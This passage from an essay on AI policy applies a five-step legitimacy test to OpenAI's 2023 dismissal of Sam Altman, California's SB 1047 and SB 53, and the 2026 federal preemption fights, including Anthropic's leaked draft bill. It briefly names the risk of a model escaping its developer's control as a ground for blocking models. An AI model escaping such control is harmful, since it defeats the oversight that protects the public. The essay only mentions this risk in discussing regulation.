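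Once a group helps to write rules, its drafts matter more than its donors. In 2019 USA Today, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model texts that companies and campaigners had written. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from such texts over eight years, more than 2,100 of which had become law. Voters usually had no way of knowing. Congress is stricter about travel than about drafts. Nobody files a report when a group emails a House office draft law, but when a House staff member accepted a three-day trip to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March, the House Committee on Ethics (2026) had to approve it beforehand, and he had to file a report within 15 days.

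### Open hearings and a vote

Hearings suit groups that advise officials or draft rules. Their main benefit is a public record that people can check later. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents that soon became public made this look absurd, and the footage damaged the industry for years, although prosecutors never charged anyone with perjury. By contrast, senators met the heads of the leading AI companies privately in September 2023, so the public could not compare what the executives said there with what they did afterwards. The sceptics should choose some of the witnesses, as in a fair citizens' assembly.

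A vote by an elected body is essential from the third level upwards, and it is most valuable when elected officials change the text. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after winning changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Some of the bill's supporters were disappointed, but the governor, unlike them, answers to New York's voters.

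### Rival experts

Rival experts provide the competition that Christiano relies on. They suit the second and third levels, where a group's influence depends on other people's trust.

Congress once employed its own experts. The Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s, answered to a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. In 1984 it published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the study. The office asked outside reviewers to examine it and then stood by it. This gave members of Congress an informed alternative to the view of the government's experts, whether or not they accepted it. Congress cut off the office's funding in 1995 and, as a result,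 now depends much more on experts whom somebody else pays.

### Independent audit

An audit suits anyone who can block decisions or make them alone, including AI companies. Illinois will be the first state to require one. Large developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

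An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what makes auditors independent. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports that these auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and that the factories cut their pollution.

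Anyone judging an AI audit should therefore ask who picks the auditor, who pays and whether anybody repeats the tests. The same questions apply if a regulator relies on an AI safety group's test to decide which models to block.

### End dates and removal

End dates suit blocking powers and any power to decide alone. An end date forces a new vote, but that vote can be a formality when the voters don't know how the power is being used. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the FBI broad access to business records until the end of 2005, and Congress then renewed the power several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. When the power next expired, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

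Removal also matters most at the two highest levels, and it too depends on information. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing towns chosen by lottery and publishing the results. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared mayors whose audits were published before the next election with those whose audits came out after it. Voters were markedly less likely to re-elect a mayor after an audit had exposed several violations, and the effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. Lenin said that elections work only where people can see what their leaders do, and the Brazilian lottery is an unusually clean test of that idea. The audits also suggest a way around Michels's problem, because the auditors took control of the information away from the people in office.

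### Who checks the advocates?

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), a summary by the trade news site The Paypers. Together with the Illinois law, the act will give the public information about these companies and give officials a way to punish them.

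Neither law places any duty on the people who campaigned for it. If the 72-hour rule proves useless, New Yorkers can vote out their legislators, but not an advocacy group that persuaded them to adopt it. The group's board can dismiss its director and its donors can leave, but the donors are often the people whose judgement most needs checking. Outsiders have only partial disclosure rules. Professional lobbyists must register and report which issues they work on, but not what text they supplied. Election spending must be reported separately, and people who act for foreign interests may also have to register.

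Politicians can misuse such rules. In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI had broken disclosure laws. Hidden foreign money is a fair concern, but a legislator who asks prosecutors to investigate campaigners may also frighten honest ones. A special licence for AI advocates would give every government a way to silence its critics.

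The gap becomes serious once a group drafts rules, and the safest way to close it is to require the officials who accept the help to disclose it. Since June 2024, German ministries have had to state in the notes to a bill whether outside interests substantially shaped its text. A congressional committee could go further and publish each draft it receives from outside, along with the author's name and funders and the passages the committee adopted. Each member could list the fellows in her office and who pays them. Voters can't remove the advocates, but they could then see what help their own representative had accepted and decide whether to vote her out.

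## Three policy disputes judged by the five steps

In three disputes between 2023 and 2026, people from the AI safety community, or companies close to it, had different levels of influence. Four OpenAI directors dismissed the company's chief executive without consulting anyone else. Advocates in California helped draft a bill that politicians rewrote and the governor then vetoed. In Washington, safety groups publicly opposed a draft law, and a few months later Anthropic circulated a different one privately.

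### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning it must put humanity's interests ahead of those of investors or staff. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman and removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example.

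By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They complained that the directors had never produced written evidence. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

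The directors explained themselves much later. In May 2024 Toner told *The TED AI Show* podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman disputed her account. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

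The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old directors had dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that they had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It also found that they had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer.

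The review and Toner's account both suggest that the dismissal came from a fairly ordinary dispute, in which the directors doubted that they could supervise a chief executive who, as they saw it, kept misleading them. Safety came into it mainly because directors who can't rely on what they are told can't judge whether a product is safe. Many people at the time described the dismissal as a coup by the AI safety community. Toner and McCauley did have ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever was helping to lead the team on controlling superintelligent AI.

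The directors claimed authority under the nonprofit's rules, which let them dismiss the chief executive, as most boards can. They were acting at the fifth level of influence, deciding alone, but only about who should run one company. Their duty to humanity gave them no further authority. A trustee who manages an orphan's money owes a duty to the child but can't claim that the child agrees with her investments, and the directors likewise had to act for humanity without being able to claim its support. Their knowledge of AI didn't add to their powers either, since a director who knew nothing about neural networks would have had the same vote.

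On the second step, the directors probably knew more than the staff did about how Altman treated the board, but their evidence was less independent than it looked. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from one executive, Mira Murati, and that some of what he reported was second-hand. Several directors reading one memo based largely on one colleague's material are much like the eleven voters who follow one report. The directors also judged the consequences poorly. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company, but nearly all its employees soon threatened to resign.

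There is almost nothing to report on the third step because nobody consulted the public. The employees' letter can't stand in for public opinion, though it is sometimes treated as a vote against the board, because employees are a tiny and unusual part of humanity. Many of them expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

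The directors' appeal to secrecy was reasonable before they dismissed Altman. If they were right about him, a warning would have given him time to turn the others against them. That reason no longer applied once he was out, but they still gave the staff and the public no examples. They may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect colleagues who had complained. Letting an outside lawyer read the evidence in confidence would have met both concerns. Of the four conditions for a justified exception, they met only the first, that the decision be narrow. It had no end date, nobody independent saw the evidence beforehand, and the board that replaced them chose the firm that later reviewed the decision. Nothing they have said since explains why they couldn't wait a week.

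The last step concerns checks. The directors lost power within five days, faster than most elected politicians could be removed. But employees, investors and Microsoft forced them out. The charter put the interests of these groups below humanity's, and humanity had no part in the removal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can act against directors of a charity who neglect its purpose, and in 2025 both bargained with OpenAI over its restructuring, but in November 2023 events moved too fast for them to act. Toner and McCauley drew a broader lesson in *The Economist* in May 2024, arguing that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves against the pressure of profit.

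### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside organisation that proposes a bill and helps draft it is called a sponsor, and the legislature names it in its published analyses. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power.

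The bill would have required companies that trained very large models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Committees in both chambers held public hearings. The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly by 48 to 16 in August, after major amendments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes in a July letter and, after Wiener had made many of them, wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

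Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it picked out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked for advice from a panel of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned against the bill.

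Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to AI News, he said the panel's work had shaped the new bill, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised its "respect for technical reality". As KQED reported, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table shows how much the text changed.

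| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or of similar ability | The same amount of computing, but only if training cost over $100 million | The same amount of computing, with the main duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
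| Main duty | Certify compliance to the state under penalty of perjury | Take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, with no threat of perjury | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | No division; the attorney general enforces the law | No division; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Independent audit | Not required | Every year from 2026 | Not required |

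Some of these changes answered real objections. Start-ups had feared that the law would apply to them, and the cost threshold reassured most of them. Software developers had feared prison for an honest mistake on a form, a danger that some opponents greatly exaggerated, and removing the perjury clause ended the argument. But the changes also replaced a duty to prevent disasters with a duty to publish plans and report accidents. Anthropic later described the law as formalising practices that responsible laboratories already followed. It had argued in its endorsement that, without the law, competition might tempt companies to disclose less. The law therefore has some effect, but it requires little change from companies that were already behaving well.

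The sponsors claimed only modest authority, and the process did not require anyone to accept that they knew best. They drafted rules, which is the third level, in an area where elected politicians had chosen the aim and could change every word. Wiener, whose name was on the bill, answered to voters in San Francisco.

It is harder to say whether they did know best. They were right that powerful models would soon raise serious security questions, a concern many opponents dismissed as science fiction in 2024. But the threshold they set for danger, based on the amount of computing used in training, now looks too high. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic's 2026 proposal starts at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the California figure. If danger begins there, SB 1047 would have left out many dangerous models, and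 Newsom had a point about smaller ones. The specialists also disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it and Li opposed it, so a legislator who wanted to defer to leading AI scientists would have had to choose which ones.

The polls on SB 1047 show how a sponsor's wording affects the answer. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes. It found 59 per cent support in July 2024 and 70 per cent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that the bill would create a new state agency and expose small start-ups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. It found 28 per cent in support and 46 per cent against. The Chamber's description was the more misleading, since the bill was aimed at the largest developers. But neither group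 told people what the two sides agreed on and then gave them time to think about it, and no citizens' assembly considered the bill. We can fairly conclude that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but nobody knows what they would have thought of SB 1047 after studying it for a weekend.

Neither side asked for an exception on grounds of urgency or secrecy. Supporters said the technology was moving fast, but they put the bill through the usual committees, and the audits would have started more than a year after it took effect. Companies could have blacked out sensitive details in the safety plans they published, but the attorney general could still have seen the full versions, which is how an ordinary law should handle secrecy.

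On the fifth step, nearly every check that suits the third level was in place: named sponsors, hearings, hostile experts, recorded votes and a governor with a veto. A conflict of interest also came to light through publicity. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had helped found Gray Swan, a company that might have sold safety services to firms the bill covered. In July 2024 he said he would give up his shares. The checks were weakest on money, because the public could learn who the sponsors were much more easily than who paid them.

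### The 2026 fight over federal law

Soon after SB 53 took effect, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to override it. They published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how the models are used. The draft would also turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law.

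Safety groups rejected the draft at once. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought it provided too little safety to justify taking authority from the states. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

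Obernolte and Trahan used the comments they had requested to rework the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, and seven weeks later they introduced the result as the FRONTIER Act. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, they narrowed the override of state law and strengthened the rules on audits and incident reports. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

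In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader John Thune, were preparing a separate bill, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Her sources considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

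### Anthropic's confidential draft

Anthropic had set out its position in June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay and a framework. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for compulsory testing of advanced models. Under the framework, governments would be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The American Bazaar (2026) reported that the company also told Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law.

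On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that it represented the proposals in the June framework. The bill was separate from the FRONTIER Act, but both relied on outside evaluators and would override state laws on frontier AI while leaving child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's bill followed California's laws in defining the harm that would justify blocking a model as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

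The differences angered safety advocates. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and only if it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The evaluators would need no licence and could vouch for their own competence. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably become harder than it is now. Hashim also found some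 improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better rules on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's federal affairs team wrote the text. Anthony Cimino, who leads the team, said that policymakers had wanted to know how the framework would look as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices", which he did not name. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his statement and argues that the text was a bad sign even as an opening bid. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

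Amodei went further on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some offices had asked for the work, that his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and that the override was too broad. He had not read the text. He said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

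Congress had passed none of these bills by then, and any still unpassed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so the next drafts may be quite different.

### The five steps applied to Washington

The safety groups and Anthropic need separate findings because they acted at different levels. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued in public and advised anyone who would listen. Those are the first two levels, and neither needs special authority. Anthropic acted at the third level by helping congressional offices with drafting. That is legitimate when the offices ask for it, but a draft should leave the aims to elected people, and this one did not. It would have required a court considering an order against a model to weigh the harm the order would do to the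 developer, its users and the public (B in the threshold p × L > B). Calvin noticed that it did not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available (p × L). Anthropic could answer that the court would already have found an imminent risk of disaster by then. Still, how much weight to give each harm is a question of values, and few congressional aides would have noticed that a sentence about court procedure helped to settle it.

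Anthropic knows as much as anyone about what its models can do, but little of that knowledge helps in deciding what a federal judge should have to consider or how to license an auditor. The draft's critics seem to have been better informed on those subjects. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The factory audits in Gujarat support his prediction, because the factories paid their auditors and Anthropic's draft also let companies pay their evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Anthropic has since admitted that its wording was faulty, and its best-known expert on AI risk had not read it.

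The safety groups' knowledge was mainly about politics. Leicht, who liked the June draft, thinks they were betting that defeating it would lead to a better deal later. So far the bet looks reasonable. A narrower override arrived within seven weeks, and in November Jacobs and her colleagues proposed much stronger federal powers than the June draft contained. But no federal law exists yet. If dangerous systems arrive in 2027, an imperfect law passed in the summer of 2026 might have done more good than a better one passed in 2028. Nobody knows whether the June draft would have passed with the groups' support, so the evidence can't show whether they were right to oppose it. Leicht thinks it probably wouldn't have passed.

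Neither group can claim that the public supported it. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, which helps anyone who wants a strict law. But few people in the Annenberg survey wanted the states to take the lead, which hardly suggests a popular movement for state control. No pollster cited so far has asked whether people would give up state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. The advertisements against Trahan left out those rules, which made informed opinion less likely. Roll Call reports that the campaign began earlier in the week the draft appeared, so Massachusetts voters heard the case against the deal before they could read its terms. People who don't know that Anthropic's draft exists can't have an opinion about it.

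Almost everyone appealed to urgency. Scott Peters, who supported the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the window for getting AI policy right was closing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. Yet Anthropic's draft would not have let the Commerce Department set or update safety standards, so Congress would have had to pass a new law each time the technology changed. Someone who expects such rapid change should want rules that officials can adjust quickly, as long as voters can still remove the people who appoint those officials.

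There was no safety reason to keep the draft bill secret, because publishing it would not have revealed dangerous information or helped a criminal or a rival laboratory. Anthropic was probably following the usual lobbying practice of showing a draft to a few friendly offices before anyone else can attack it. This breaks no rule, but the exception for dangerous facts does not cover it. A company writing the law for its own industry should not be able to keep a draft secret to avoid an early fight.

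The two drafts faced very different checks. Obernolte and Trahan put their names on 269 pages, asked for objections and changed the text. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had criticised the June draft and then praised the changes, according to Capitol Releases. Anthropic also changed course within days, but only because somebody leaked its draft. Leaks are a poor safeguard because nobody can count on them. If Congress had required offices to publish the outside drafts they receive, Bullock and Calvin could have pointed out the flaws in September, and Anthropic might have avoided some embarrassment.

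### The cases compared

| Step | OpenAI's board, 2023 | SB 1047's sponsors, 2024 | Safety groups against the June draft, 2026 | Anthropic's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | Legal power to dismiss one man; no mandate from humanity | Drafting for elected politicians | Arguing and advising only | Drafting at the request of some offices, but it decided questions of value |
| 2. Knowledge | Probably good on Altman's conduct, bad on the consequences | Good on the general danger, mixed on how to measure it | Plausible political bet, not yet tested | Excellent on models, poor on the law it drafted |
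| 3. The public | Nobody asked | Support for safety tests; conflicting polls on the bill | Support for regulation, but no poll on the trade | Nobody could ask, because the draft was confidential |
| 4. Urgency and secrecy | Secrecy defensible before the dismissal, not after | No exception sought | No secrecy; urgency cut both ways | No good reason for secrecy |
| 5. Checks | Removal worked, but for staff and investors | Hearings, amendments, votes and a veto | Open debate, with misleading advertisements | A leak |
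| Where evidence is thin | The full review is unpublished | Informed public opinion; some funding | Whether the June draft could have passed | Which offices saw the text and how they used it |

OpenAI's board came closest to the conduct that Lenin's critics feared. Four people acted in the name of humanity, consulted nobody outside their own circle, and expected everyone else to trust their judgement without explaining the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff that Friday afternoon were in a similar position to Trotsky's worker, who stood up and asked what he was supposed to do now.

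The best argument against this finding is that the board was a check on somebody more powerful. Altman ran a company whose decisions could affect everyone, and his directors, the only people with the authority to stop him, believed he was misleading them. Unlike Lenin's Central Committee, they used a power the rules gave them and lost it within days. This is a strong defence of dismissing him, but a much weaker one of their silence afterwards. If the directors had published even two of Toner's later examples that weekend, the staff might still have sided with Altman, but they and the public would have had some evidence for judging the dismissal.

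SB 1047 was ordinary advocacy. Its sponsors wrote their theory about a danger into a bill, which other people then amended, voted on and finally vetoed. The sponsors came back with a weaker bill. A critic could reply that the process was less open than it looks, because a few well-funded groups chose the starting text and most legislators could not have written an alternative. This is partly true, but OpenAI, Google and Meta could all afford their own experts, and the amendments show that opponents understood the text well enough to change its main provisions.

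The campaign against the June draft was also ordinary advocacy, though not a very honest example. Leicht would object that groups which frighten politicians away from any compromise have something close to a veto. They could make a deal politically risky for Trahan, but they could not stop her from introducing a revised one, which she did.

Anthropic's draft was ordinary lobbying, but it showed one of the four warning signs because it got no feedback from the people the law would affect until a journalist published it. In the company's defence, it circulated the proposal to elected officials who were free to ignore it, as every large industry does. That defence would be enough for an ordinary company, but Anthropic asks for more trust because it says it builds dangerous systems in order to make them safe. Legislators who give it that trust need to see what it writes when it expects nobody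 else to read it.
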